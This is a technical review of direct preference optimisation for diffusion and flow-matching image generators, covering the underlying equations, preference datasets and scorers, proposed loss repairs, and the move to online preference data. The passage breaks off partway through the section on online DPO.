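# Preference-based alignment of generative models after DPO

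## Background: how image generators learn from preferences with DPO

Preference-based alignment is a training stage that moves a generative model towards the outputs people pick in side-by-side comparisons. An image generator first learns from a large collection of captioned pictures, which teaches it to produce plausible images but not necessarily the ones people want. In *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024) describe the typical gap, where images are technically sound but miss an artistic nuance or part of a complicated prompt. To close this gap, developers show people two images made for the same prompt, record which one they preferred (the winner) and which they did not (the loser), and use those records to adjust the model.

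Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on preferences with a single loss function and no reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Wallace and colleagues adapted it for image generators in the same year and called the result Diffusion-DPO. Developers still use DPO. *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a DPO stage on human-annotated pairs for an image generator. Many later papers try to improve on Diffusion-DPO or replace it, first for images and then for video, sound and 3D objects, and most start from the same few equations.

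### Diffusion models and flow matching

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. To train one, developers take a real image x₀, pick a noise level t at random, and mix in Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = a_t · x₀ + b_t · ε

As t rises, a_t shrinks and b_t grows, until almost nothing of the image remains. The network receives the noisy image, the noise level and the prompt c, and has to predict the noise that went in. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction ε̂, averaged over images, noise levels and draws of noise:

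L_diffusion = E ‖ ε̂(x_t, t, c) − ε ‖²

The denoising error is the quantity inside the average for one image at one noise level. Most of what follows depends on it.

Flow matching is a close relative. In its common form, which *ReflexFlow* (2025) writes out, the noisy image is x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε, so that it travels along a straight line from the picture to the noise as t goes from 0 to 1. The velocity along that line is the same everywhere, namely ε − x₀, and the network learns to predict it:

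L_flow = E ‖ v̂(x_t, t, c) − (ε − x₀) ‖²

A numerical solver generates an image by starting from pure noise and following the predicted velocities. The two families differ little for preference training because both losses are squared errors computed at a random noise level.

DPO in its original form needs the likelihood of an output, meaning the probability that the model assigns to it, which is hard to compute for diffusion models. A language model that writes one token at a time computes the probability of each token given the ones before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole text (Chen, 2026, *How Generative Models Generate*). A diffusion model could reach the same picture along countless denoising paths, and the likelihood is the total over all of them.

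A deterministic sampler leaves only one possible path to each picture, and the picture's likelihood then has an exact formula. The log-density changes along the trajectory at a rate equal to minus the divergence of the velocity field, which measures how strongly the flow spreads out at each point. Training on this likelihood would require adding up the divergence over the whole trajectory, for every picture, at every update. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, call this computationally intensive and add that differentiating through a full sampling trajectory can make the gradients vanish or explode. The exact likelihood therefore takes too much computation to use in training.

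The usual substitute is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which takes little compute to estimate and never exceeds the true log-likelihood. For a diffusion model, the ELBO splits into one term per denoising step, each measuring how far the model's step is from the ideal one. With Gaussian noise, these terms reduce to weighted denoising errors. *Preference Alignment on Diffusion Model* (Wu, Si and colleagues, 2025) can therefore present ordinary diffusion training as minimising a bound on the negative log-likelihood. A low denoising error on a picture is a rough proxy for a high likelihood of that picture.

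### The objective that the methods share

Suppose for the moment that a function r(c, x) scores how much people like output x for prompt c. Simply maximising the score is a bad idea. Any learned score is accurate only near the outputs it has seen, and the model may collapse onto a few high-scoring ones. Rafailov and colleagues give both reasons for the standard remedy, which subtracts a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model:

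maximise E[ r(c, x) ] − β · KL( p ‖ p_ref )

Here p is the policy, the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over outputs. The frozen copy p_ref is the reference model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model.

This problem has an exact solution:

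p_best(x | c) = p_ref(x | c) · exp( r(c, x) / β ) / Z(c)

The best policy multiplies each output's probability under the reference model by an exponential of its reward, and Z(c) rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one. If the reference model produces two images equally often and their rewards differ by one unit, the better image becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1 and about 148 times as likely at β = 0.2. A small β thus increases reward but reduces variety and, as Lai and colleagues note, makes the policy more likely to exploit flaws in the reward. An output with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability, whatever its reward.

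This solution is hard to reach because Z(c) is a sum over every possible output, which no one can compute for images or texts. The established method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, avoids computing it. Developers first fit a reward model to human comparisons, then repeatedly sample from the policy and update it to make high-scoring samples more likely. This requires training several networks and drawing fresh samples throughout.

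### From Bradley–Terry to DPO

Human comparisons arrive as choices, not as scores, and the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, links the two. It assumes that every output has a hidden score and that the chance of a person preferring the winner x_w to the loser x_l depends only on the gap between their scores:

P( x_w beats x_l ) = σ( r(c, x_w) − r(c, x_l) ), with σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

A score gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored output a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Because each output has a single score, the model cannot represent circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Fitting a reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which is the same as minimising the sum of −log σ(gap) over all pairs.

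DPO comes from putting this together with the exact solution above. Taking logarithms of that solution and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that would be optimal for it:

r(c, x) = β · log[ p_best(x | c) / p_ref(x | c) ] + β · log Z(c)

The troublesome Z(c) depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for winner and loser and drops out when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains contains nothing but the policy and the reference model, and one can fit the policy to the recorded choices directly:

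L_DPO = −E log σ( β · log[ p(x_w | c) / p_ref(x_w | c) ] − β · log[ p(x_l | c) / p_ref(x_l | c) ] )

The policy now both generates outputs and provides an implicit reward, which is its log-ratio to the reference model. Each update raises the winner's likelihood and lowers the loser's, with a larger weight when the implicit reward ranks the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a language model could degenerate without this weighting. On models of up to six billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and matched or improved on it in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

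Rafailov et al. also proved, under mild assumptions, that the change of variables loses no generality, since for any reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model, some policy expresses an equivalent one. This result concerns only what the policy can represent. Training on a finite set of pairs tests the implicit reward only on the outputs in those pairs, and the policy's behaviour on other outputs depends on how the network generalises.

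### Diffusion-DPO

This loss requires the likelihood of a finished picture, which takes too much computation to obtain from an image generator. Wallace and colleagues instead used the likelihood of a complete denoising path, which can be computed because the path is a chain of small Gaussian steps and the network gives the probability of each. They defined the reward on whole paths and placed the KL penalty on the distribution over paths. This penalty is never smaller than the one on finished pictures, so it is somewhat stricter. The DPO derivation then works as before, but with ratios of path likelihoods, averaged over all the denoising paths that could have ended in the winner or the loser.

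This average takes a lot of computation, because a path has hundreds of steps, up to about a thousand, and both the policy and the reference model would have to evaluate each step for both pictures. Since −log σ is convex, Jensen's inequality allows the average to move outside it, which gives an upper bound on the intended loss. By the same inequality, training can evaluate a single random step and multiply by the number of steps T instead of summing over the path.

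The path that led to a given picture is still unknown, and sampling from the paths that end there is intractable. Wallace and colleagues therefore substituted the forward process, adding noise to the finished picture exactly as in ordinary training. This is an approximation, not another bound, and its accuracy depends on how closely the model's denoising retraces the noising. A lower training loss therefore does not strictly guarantee a lower value of the original loss.

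Every remaining term compares one Gaussian step with another, and so reduces to a denoising error times a weight that depends on the noise level. Write e(x) for the policy's denoising error on picture x, e_ref(x) for the reference model's, and s for a scale that absorbs β, T and the weight. Then

L_Diffusion-DPO = −E log σ( s · { [ e_ref(x_w) − e(x_w) ] − [ e_ref(x_l) − e(x_l) ] } )

The loss falls when the policy denoises the preferred image better than the reference model does, and the rejected image worse. Replacing the log-likelihood in DPO's loss with the ELBO, and estimating it at one random noise level, gives much the same formula. Liu and colleagues point out that the formula also assumes a preference for the finished image holds equally at every denoising step, although early steps determine the image's coarse structure and late steps its detail.

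Suppose that at some noise level the reference model's denoising error is 0.12 on the winner and 0.14 on the loser, and that after some training the policy's errors are 0.10 and 0.15. The winner's error has fallen by 0.02 and the loser's has risen by 0.01, so the margin is 0.03. With an illustrative scale of 100, the loss is −log σ(3), or about 0.049. At the start of training, when the policy and reference model were identical, the margin was zero and the loss was log 2, or about 0.693. The weight on this pair's gradient has also dropped, from 0.5 to about 0.047, so further updates come mostly from pairs with smaller or negative margins. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in error, so a policy that had become worse on both pictures, by 0.01 on the winner and 0.04 on the loser, would have the same loss. Several known failures of DPO stem from this.

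The formula has the same form for flow matching. The loss in *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* has the same log-sigmoid and four error terms, but the errors are in the predicted velocity.

### Datasets, scorers and GenEval

The best-known public source of preference pairs is Pick-a-Pic, which Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected through a web application. Anyone could type a prompt, see two images, and choose one or declare a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user chose again. The version used in their experiments has 583,747 training examples from 37,523 prompts and 4,375 users. The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and early variants of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), with varying levels of classifier-free guidance, a sampling technique that increases the prompt's influence. Researchers still use the dataset;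 *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), for example, uses the histories of the 631 most active users to study how tastes differ.

Asking people about every new image is slow, so researchers train scorers to predict their preferences. Kirstain and colleagues made PickScore by fine-tuning CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text, on the Pick-a-Pic choices. It agreed with users on 70.5% of held-out pairs, counting half a point where either side had a tie, against 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guessing. The comparison with experts slightly favors PickScore, because the experts, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers, judged prompts that other people had written without knowing what those people had in mind. Kirstain and colleagues also noticed that PickScore often chose a prettier image than plain CLIP did, sometimes at the expense of faithfulness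 to the prompt.

Two other scorers, HPS v2 and ImageReward, appear in almost every later experiment. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) built HPS v2 by fine-tuning CLIP on 798,090 choices over 433,760 pairs of images. The choices came from 57 paid annotators, rather than from volunteers using their own prompts as in Pick-a-Pic, and the images included photographs as well as the output of nine generators. *ImageReward* (2023) used a smaller dataset of 136,892 compared pairs from 8,878 prompts. Its annotators rated each image for alignment with the text, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking the images.

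PickScore, HPS v2 and ImageReward each give a single number for overall preference, but they are not interchangeable. In the accuracies that Liu and colleagues collected, PickScore leads HPS v2 on Pick-a-Pic by 70.5% to 67.4%, while HPS v2 leads PickScore on its own dataset by 83.3% to 79.8%. ImageReward trails on both, at 61.1% and 70.6%. Each scorer partly reflects the raters and images behind its training data. Liu and colleagues warn against judging a model by the scorer that guided its training, or by a closely related one, because the score can rise without any improvement that people would notice.

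*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) tests whether an image shows what its prompt describes. Its 553 prompts come from templates such as "a photo of a [COLOR] [OBJECT]" and cover six tasks: one object, two objects, counting, colours, relative position, and giving two objects different colours. An object detector finds what is in the image, CLIP classifies the colours, and the image counts as correct only if every element of the prompt is right. The verdicts matched those of human annotators 83% of the time, while annotators matched one another 88% of the time. The detector has trouble with overlapping objects of the same kind and with clip art, and the test does not measure beauty.

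In 2023, the best model that Ghosh and colleagues tested on GenEval scored 61% overall, and no model placed objects correctly in more than 15% of images. *RAISE* (2026) has since reached 94% by repeatedly revising and checking each image, without further training the generator. A high GenEval score is therefore now weak evidence about whether a method of preference training is needed.

| Measure | Human judgements behind it | What the number means | Stable Diffusion 1.5, before and after Diffusion-DPO |
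|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 583,747 choices by users of a web application | Predicted preference of the person who wrote the prompt | 21.31 → 21.71 |
| HPS v2 | 798,090 choices by paid annotators | Predicted preference of those annotators | 26.96 → 27.46 |
| ImageReward | 136,892 pairs from detailed ratings and rankings | Predicted ranking by those annotators | −0.08 → 0.22 |
| GenEval | None in training; 6,000 annotations as a check | Share of images with the right objects, counts, colours and positions | not measured |

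The last column comes from *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025), which scored an older generator on PartiPrompts, a standard collection of test captions. The changes look small because the scales are narrow. Under PickScore's formula, an image that scores 0.40 higher than another has a predicted win rate of about 60%.

### What Diffusion-DPO achieved at first

The Stable Diffusion 3 paper, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), reports an early test of Diffusion-DPO with human judges. The developers tuned a two-billion-parameter model for 4,000 steps and an eight-billion-parameter model for 2,000, training only small matrices added to each. They asked people to compare images from the tuned and untuned models on 128 captions from PartiPrompts, with about three voters for each comparison. People preferred the tuned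 models, whose pictures were generally more attractive and contained better-spelt text. The study is small, but it shows that a short run with the simple DPO loss, using little compute, could visibly improve what was then a leading generator.

*InPO* (2025), which proposes a competing method, used automatic scorers to compare supervised fine-tuning with Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate preferred images, improved the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 but clearly made SDXL worse. The paper attributes this to the images in Pick-a-Pic being worse than those SDXL already makes. Diffusion-DPO improved both models on the same data. A plausible explanation is that imitation pulls a strong model down to the quality of the preferred images, whereas a loss based on the difference between preferred and rejected images can still push the model towards better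 images when both are poor. However, these results rely on automatic scorers, and one of them, PickScore, was itself trained on Pick-a-Pic.

### Offline, online and on-policy data

Offline data, such as Pick-a-Pic, are preference pairs that developers collect before training and leave unchanged. Online data are outputs sampled from the current model, or a very recent version of it, and judged by a person or a scorer during training. "On-policy" is a stricter term for samples from exactly the policy that the next update will change. Wu and colleagues count a method as online but off-policy if it gathers samples during training from a model other than the one it updates.

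The original DPO recipe fell between these cases. Rafailov and colleagues had the reference model generate both outputs of every pair, so the data were on-policy at the first update and became less so with each later one. They expected developers to reuse public datasets made with other models, and suggested first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred outputs to bring it closer to the data. Results in *InPO* suggest that this is poor advice when the generator is already better than its dataset. A developer who trains a new model on Pick-a-Pic, which was made with other models, starts off-policy and moves further away during training. Liu and colleagues identify this mismatch as a particular weakness of DPO.

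Researchers who have gone beyond Diffusion-DPO disagree about whether fixed preference pairs are enough or the model needs judgements on its own new samples. They also disagree about the objective. Some try to fix problems with the pairwise loss, while others return to reinforcement learning against a reward model, using newer methods such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It is also unclear which kinds of output the basic method works for, since most of the early evidence concerns single still images, and a video or a piece of music can have flaws that one choice between two samples hardly records.

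## The case for keeping fixed preference pairs and improving the loss

Fixed preference pairs can record what people actually chose, which is the best reason to keep using them. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trains the policy on a prediction of those choices, whose errors the policy can exploit. Lai and colleagues also call that stage unstable and expensive to run.

Training on stored pairs avoids all of this and works much like supervised learning. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-DPO*, make the similarity plain by writing out the gradient of the Diffusion-DPO loss. With m for the margin and s for the scale, it is

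gradient = s · σ(−s·m) · [ gradient of e(x_w) − gradient of e(x_l) ]

The bracketed term applies ordinary fine-tuning to the winner and the reverse to the loser, and the factor in front sets the step size. Each image in a pair needs two network evaluations, one by the policy and one by the reference model. Generating 16 new images with 40 denoising steps each would need at least 640 evaluations.

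Large sets of human judgements already exist. The second version of Pick-a-Pic has 851,293 pairs, and the newer HPDv3 has 1.17 million comparisons. Developers still choose to train new models, such as ERNIE-Image, on fixed preference pairs. In *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recommend offline training to teams that lack the compute or the engineering for online reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in about 21 GPU-hours.

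Some offline preference labels, however, come from models rather than people. Lu and colleagues labeled their pairs with HPS v2.1, an automatic scorer. Using a reward model this way takes little compute because it runs only once, but the policy still learns from a prediction of human choices.

### How the preferred image can become less likely

If the pairs stay fixed, most of the room for improvement is in the loss. A serious defect of the Diffusion-DPO loss is that it can fall even when the policy gets worse at denoising the preferred image. Suppose training raises the winner's denoising error from 0.12 to 0.13 and the loser's from 0.14 to 0.20. The errors have grown by 0.01 and 0.06, so the margin is 0.05. With the illustrative scale of 100 from the earlier example, the loss falls from 0.693 to about 0.007, which is lower than the 0.049 for the policy that had become better at denoising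 the winner. The preferred image has probably become less likely, with the lost probability going to images that nobody judged.

In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found this pattern when they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO. Over 2,000 steps, errors on both winners and losers tended to rise while the margin kept growing, and image quality could deteriorate.

The cause is that one network denoises both images. They answer the same prompt and often have much in common, so an update that spoils the loser can spoil the winner too. Write G_w and G_l for the gradients of the two errors, η for the step size and λ for the weight on the loser, which is 1 in DPO. To first order, one update changes the winner's error by

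−η · ( ‖G_w‖² − λ · G_w·G_l )

If the two gradients point in similar directions and the loser's is larger, the bracket is negative and the winner's error rises. Fu and colleagues therefore shrink the loser's weight just enough to prevent this:

λ_safe = (1 − μ) · ‖g_w‖² / ( g_w·g_l )

Here g_w and g_l are gradients with respect to the network's output, which training computes anyway, and μ is a safety margin between 0 and 1. If ‖g_w‖² is 1 and g_w·g_l is 2, for example, giving the loser full weight would raise the winner's error, while a weight of one half would hold it steady. When g_w·g_l is zero or negative, the loser's gradient doesn't raise the winner's error, so its weight needs no limit.

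When Fu and colleagues added the safeguard to Diffusion-DPO on SDXL, the average win rate against the untuned model rose from 54.3% to 57.6%. The safeguard also raised the win rate of two other losses, DSPO (from 49.5% to 57.5%) and DMPO (from 57.0% to 60.8%). However, its derivation holds only for very small steps, and the exact condition involves gradients with respect to the network's parameters, which the safeguard approximates with output gradients to save computation. The margin μ allows for the difference between the two but does not guarantee that the winner's error never rises.

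Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCPO*, replace the loser's term altogether. Without its sigmoid and reference model, the DPO loss is the winner's error minus the loser's error, and it has no lower limit, because the loser's error can grow forever. The sigmoid keeps the full loss above zero, but the loss still falls whenever the loser's error grows. FlowCPO adds two errors instead of subtracting one from the other:

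L_FlowCPO = E ‖ (1 − b)·v_old + b·v − u_w ‖² + λ · E ‖ (1 + b)·v_old − b·v − u_l ‖²

Here v is the velocity that the policy predicts, v_old is the prediction of a slowly updated average of recent policies, u_w and u_l are the true velocities for the winner and loser, and b is a constant, 0.5 by default. The first term pulls the policy towards the winner. The second term reflects the policy's prediction about v_old and fits the reflection to the loser, which pushes the policy away from the loser. For example, if velocities are single numbers with v_old = 0, u_l = 1 and b = 0.5, the second term is smallest at v = −2. This minimum limits how far the term pushes the policy, whereas subtracting the loser's error would set no limit.

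Han and colleagues tested the FlowCPO loss on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. For each prompt, they generated 16 images with the untuned model and kept the best and the worst, as rated by a scorer for the skill being tested. At a guidance strength of 3, FlowCPO scored 0.84 on GenEval, compared with 0.81 for DPO, 0.74 for fine-tuning on the best images alone and 0.59 for the untuned model. In a separate test of legible text in images, FlowCPO scored 0.87 and DPO 0.74. These scores are averages over five training runs, which is unusually careful for this literature.

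The experiments also show roughly how much harm the loser's term can do. In a simplified loss, subtracting the loser's error at full weight gave a GenEval score of 0.70, slightly below the 0.72 without losers, and clearly lowered the scores for general image quality. FlowCPO's mirrored term gave 0.84 at the same weight, but training diverged with either term at ten times the weight. When Han and colleagues trained for general preference instead, DPO's GenEval score dropped from 0.59 to 0.39, while FlowCPO's rose to 0.65.

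Results for FlowCPO were less favourable when Han and colleagues trained on about 10,000 pairs of images from other generators, which volunteers had labelled. FlowCPO had the best GenEval score, at 0.70, compared with 0.68 for fine-tuning on winners and 0.65 for DPO, each at its best setting. But fine-tuning on winners did better on PickScore, HPS v2.1 and ImageReward. FlowCPO showed clear gains only when a scorer had labelled the model's own images, so those gains give little support to the argument that fixed pairs preserve human judgements.

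### The fading weight and the frozen reference model

Li, Xu and colleagues object instead that DPO stops learning too early. The weight s · σ(−s·m) shrinks quickly once the policy separates winner from loser. They argue that this may be acceptable for text, but that image quality improves through many small corrections, and a preferred image can still have local flaws. The scale s also controls both how fast the weight shrinks and how large the steps are. With a typical value such as 2,500, developers need learning rates around 10⁻⁸ to keep training stable.

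Linear-DPO removes s from the front and replaces the sigmoid with a straight line:

w = 0.5 − 0.2·s·m, kept between 0.01 and 1

L_Linear-DPO = E [ w · ( e(x_w) − e(x_l) ) ]

Training treats w as a constant when computing the gradient. The lower limit of 0.01 ensures no pair drops out completely. Li, Xu and colleagues found that a much higher limit led to over-optimisation, which is unsurprising because the loss then keeps pushing up the loser's error.

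The straight line alone probably explains little of the improvement. At a scaled margin s·m of 1, the new weight is 0.30 and the sigmoid gives 0.27. At 3, the new weight has already reached its floor of 0.01, while the sigmoid still gives 0.047. In a small test of four weight curves the linear one did have the highest PickScore, but two other changes seem more important for keeping the updates going. The scale is much smaller, at 250 or 500, and the reference model moves. After every update, its parameters shift slightly towards the policy's:

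reference ← γ · reference + (1 − γ) · policy

Updating the reference model during training reduces the gap between it and the model being trained, which brings the margins back towards zero and increases the gradient again. The best value of γ, which controls the update speed, was 0.995. Faster updates, with γ at 0.9 or 0.99, did worse than a frozen reference model.

Linear-DPO's gain over Diffusion-DPO depends on the generator. On prompts from Pick-a-Pic, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 4.38 on HPSv3 (a successor to HPS v2) after Diffusion-DPO and 5.25 after Linear-DPO. SDXL scored 7.16 with both methods. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a flow-matching model, went from 7.79 to 8.22.

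*Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* also proposes a moving reference model, but one that moves in jumps. Its authors first replaced the reference model with the current policy every 32 iterations, and the generator lost its ability to make plausible images. They concluded that a reference model that has itself degenerated can no longer restrain the policy. Their solution is to track how far the reference model has drifted from the original one:

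drift ≈ T · | average of [ e_ref(x_w) − e_original(x_w) ] |

Once the drift passes a threshold, the reference model stays frozen. This limit doesn't apply to the policy, so it can keep exploring.

Lu and colleagues keep the reference model fixed and halve β, the strength of the tie to it, over the course of training. They also multiply β by 2σ(δ) − 1, where δ is the gap between the scorer's ratings of the winner and loser. A gap of 1 gives a factor of 0.46 and a gap of 3 gives 0.91, so training distinguishes slightly better winners from much better ones.

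Hong, Paul and colleagues proposed MaPO in 2024. It drops the reference model because they were concerned that this model and the preference data often come from different distributions. In the SDXL comparison by Li, Xu and colleagues, MaPO scored highest for aesthetics but raised PickScore on the Pick-a-Pic prompts only from 22.29 to 22.32, while Diffusion-DPO reached 22.71.

Linear-DPO, FlowCPO and the two methods just described all loosen the tie to the starting model, and each has reported gains. This is fairly good evidence that a permanently frozen reference model limits Diffusion-DPO's performance. The failed versions suggest that developers should loosen the tie slowly rather than remove it.

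### Noise levels and denoising paths

Diffusion-DPO treats all noise levels alike. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* shows that the implicit reward is much smaller at the noisiest levels, where the model settles the composition of the image. Preferences about composition therefore have too little influence. The paper's remedy is to sample those levels more often and to multiply the implicit reward by

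w(t) = 1 + k · norm( 1 / √SNR(t) )

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, norm rescales the values over time, and k sets the range. The weight never drops below 1 because small weights would also weaken the tie to the reference model and could make the generator degenerate.

Together with the moving reference model, this raised Diffusion-DPO's win rate against untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, averaged over five scorers, from 69.4% to 78.8% on Pick-a-Pic prompts and from 64.9% to 78.2% on PartiPrompts.

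Lu and colleagues turn to Diffusion-DPO's use of fresh noise in place of each picture's real denoising path. Their method, PNAPO, works for rectified flow, the straight-line form of flow matching. If developers save the noise x_T from which the model made each image, they can reconstruct any point on the nearly straight path:

x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · x_T

The rest of the loss is the usual DPO comparison of velocity errors, with x_T − x_0 as the true velocity. Each training example now contains a prompt, two images, two noise samples and the scorer's gap.

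Saving the noise accounts for only part of the reported improvement. On FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, Diffusion-DPO reached an HPS v2.1 score of 30.84. Adding only the saved noise raised this to 31.08, and adding only the varying β raised it to 30.96. Adding both raised it to 31.71, so most of the improvement appears only when they are combined. HPS v2.1 also labelled the training pairs, so its scores are biased here, but the GenEval score rose too, from 0.66 to 0.69. Training took 35 GPU-hours, compared with 422 for Diffusion-DPO.

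The proof that saved noise gives a more accurate path assumes that the noise comes from the current policy. The saved noise comes from the model that made the images, so the assumption becomes less accurate as training proceeds. In practice, published datasets usually keep only the finished images, so a developer who wants to use saved noise has to generate new pairs and have a person or a model judge them.

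### Mislabelled pairs and a dispute about theory

Preference labels include misclicks and reflect people's different tastes. DPO handles both badly because it gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks opposite to their labels. If the scaled margin is 3 on a correctly labelled pair and −3 on a pair with the labels swapped, their gradient weights are 0.047 and 0.953, so the mislabelled pair gets about twenty times as much weight.

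Li, Yang and colleagues, in *α-DPO*, trace this sensitivity to the kind of divergence that DPO minimises. Forward KL averages over the outputs of the target distribution, here the one that the preferences imply, and heavily penalises a policy that gives any of them too little probability. Reverse KL averages over the policy's own outputs, so the policy can ignore some of the target's outputs and concentrate on others. Li, Yang and colleagues argue that existing DPO losses amount to forward KL, which forces the policy to make room for mislabelled winners as well. They use the α-divergence instead, which in a common convention is

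D_α(target ‖ policy) = [ 1 − ∫ target^α · policy^(1−α) ] / [ α(1 − α) ]

The α-divergence becomes forward KL as α approaches 1 and reverse KL as α approaches 0. For values in between, its gradient weights each target output by (policy / target)^(1−α). If the target makes an image 100 times as likely as the policy does, the image has a weight of 1 under forward KL but 0.1 at α = 0.5. This reduces the influence of implausible winners. The method also adjusts α during training to suit the observed preferences, and it outperformed existing baselines on synthetic and real data.

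A drawback of discounting likely labelling errors is that the loss will also discount unusual but sincere preferences that look like errors. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025) proposes a "minority-aware" version of DPO for subjective and uncertain labels.

The theory behind these methods is not settled. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025), the source of DMPO, also finds that Diffusion-DPO approximately minimises forward KL, and proposes reverse KL instead. Han and colleagues classify DPO for flow models as implicitly reverse KL and switch to forward KL. They base their classification on the reward-maximisation problem from which DPO was derived, and call the connection heuristic, while the DMPO result concerns the gradient of the loss when the samples come from the reference model. Both groups report better images after switching in opposite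 directions, so the direction of the KL divergence is unlikely to be what makes these methods work. Their other changes, such as FlowCPO's bounded loser term, seem a better explanation.

### How fair the comparisons are

| Repair | Defect it targets | Generator | Measure | Plain DPO | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-SDPO | Winner's error rises | SDXL | Average win rate against the untuned model | 54.3% | 57.6% |
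| FlowCPO | No limit on the push away from the loser | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Linear-DPO | Fading weight, frozen reference model | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | HPSv3, Pick-a-Pic prompts | 7.79 | 8.22 |
| Reference updates and timestep weighting | Frozen reference model, neglected noise levels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Average win rate against the untuned model | 69.4% | 78.8% |
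| Saved noise and varying β | Inaccurate denoising paths | FLUX.1-dev | GenEval | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Each row of this table uses a different generator, and none of these experiments compares any of the five repairs with another, so they cannot show which repair is best. The α-DPO results do not help, because they are also comparisons with earlier baselines.

The largest gain in the table, on Stable Diffusion 1.5, is the least impressive because plain Diffusion-DPO is easy to beat on that model. Simply fine-tuning on the winners had an average win rate of 76.8% on the same prompts. The repaired loss's win rate was only two points higher on average, and 0.3 points higher on prompts from HPDv2, the dataset used to train HPS v2. SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium are more informative tests, because fine-tuning on the winners lowered their HPSv3 scores.

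Uneven tuning is another problem. Li, Xu and colleagues searched for the best scale for Linear-DPO and chose its best checkpoint, but they used released versions of competing models where these existed and took DMPO's scores from the DMPO paper. Lu and colleagues retrained most of their baselines with identical settings, which is fairer, although settings that suit one loss may not suit another.

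The most useful comparisons add one repair to several losses. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* added its changes to both Diffusion-DPO and DSPO, and the average win rate on Pick-a-Pic prompts rose by 9.4 points for Diffusion-DPO but only 0.6 for DSPO. DSPO started from 76.9%, so it may have had less left to fix. This suggests that the repairs overlap, so a developer who combined all five should not expect their gains to add up. Diffusion-SDPO's safeguard produced more consistent gains, of 3 to 8 points on all three losses.

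Nearly all of these scores come from automatic judges. Lu and colleagues also ran a human study, but it had only ten participants, who judged 20 pairs each. They favoured the new method 56% of the time overall and 72% of the time for visual appeal, but only 52% for faithfulness to the prompt. The study is too small to establish that people would notice the difference between one improved loss and another.

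The choice of pairs can matter more than the choice of loss. Li, Xu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on three datasets and measured HPSv3 on the HPDv2 prompts, where the untuned model scored 12.18. On Pick-a-Pic, whose images mostly come from weaker generators, Diffusion-DPO lowered the score to 11.59 and Linear-DPO lowered it to 11.84. On 210,008 pairs of real photographs and images from stronger generators, the scores rose to 13.27 and 13.62. Changing the data therefore raised the score by about 1.7 points, while changing the loss raised it by about 0.3. (Elsewhere the same paper gives 12.84 for Diffusion-DPO on the better data, which would make these gains about 1.3 and 0.8.) The better loss did not make up for poor pairs, and any fixed dataset will eventually become poor as generators improve.

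## The case for fresh preference pairs with the same simple loss

A fixed set of preference pairs can also go out of date during a single training run. A label comparing two outputs is most useful while the policy still produces outputs like them. As the policy changes, the flaws in the stored rejected outputs become rare, and new flaws appear that nobody has labelled. Some researchers conclude that DPO's main weakness is its stale data, so they keep the pairwise loss and replace the pairs with new ones sampled from the model being trained.

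*Step-Video-T2V Technical Report* (2025) describes this problem in a video generator with 30 billion parameters. The team applied DPO to human ratings of the model's own videos, and quality improved until the model could easily tell winners from losers. By then distorted videos had become rare, but the training pairs still came from earlier versions of the model. The paper suggests that these outdated pairs caused the plateau. The DPO loss could also have caused it, because it gives less weight to pairs the model already separates well. A loss that reduced this weight more slowly would get more out of the old pairs, but only new pairs can contain the model's current mistakes.

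Fresh pairs also help with a failure described earlier, in which DPO moves probability to images that nobody judged. Fixed data cannot correct this, but if the policy generates its own training data, those images appear in the next batch, where a judge can mark them as losers. *3D-Properties* (2024) provides some support from language models. It found that DPO on mathematics problems was most stable when both answers in a pair came from the policy.

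### Online and iterative DPO

Online DPO repeats five steps throughout training:

1. Sample K outputs for each prompt from the current policy.
2. Ask a judge, which may be a person or a model, to rank them.
3. Pair the best output with the worst.
4. Update the policy on these pairs with the usual DPO loss.
5. Discard the pairs and start again with the updated policy.

Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran this loop on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL in *Towards General Preference Alignment*. They sampled eight images per prompt with only 10 denoising steps each, so producing each pair took 80 denoising steps.

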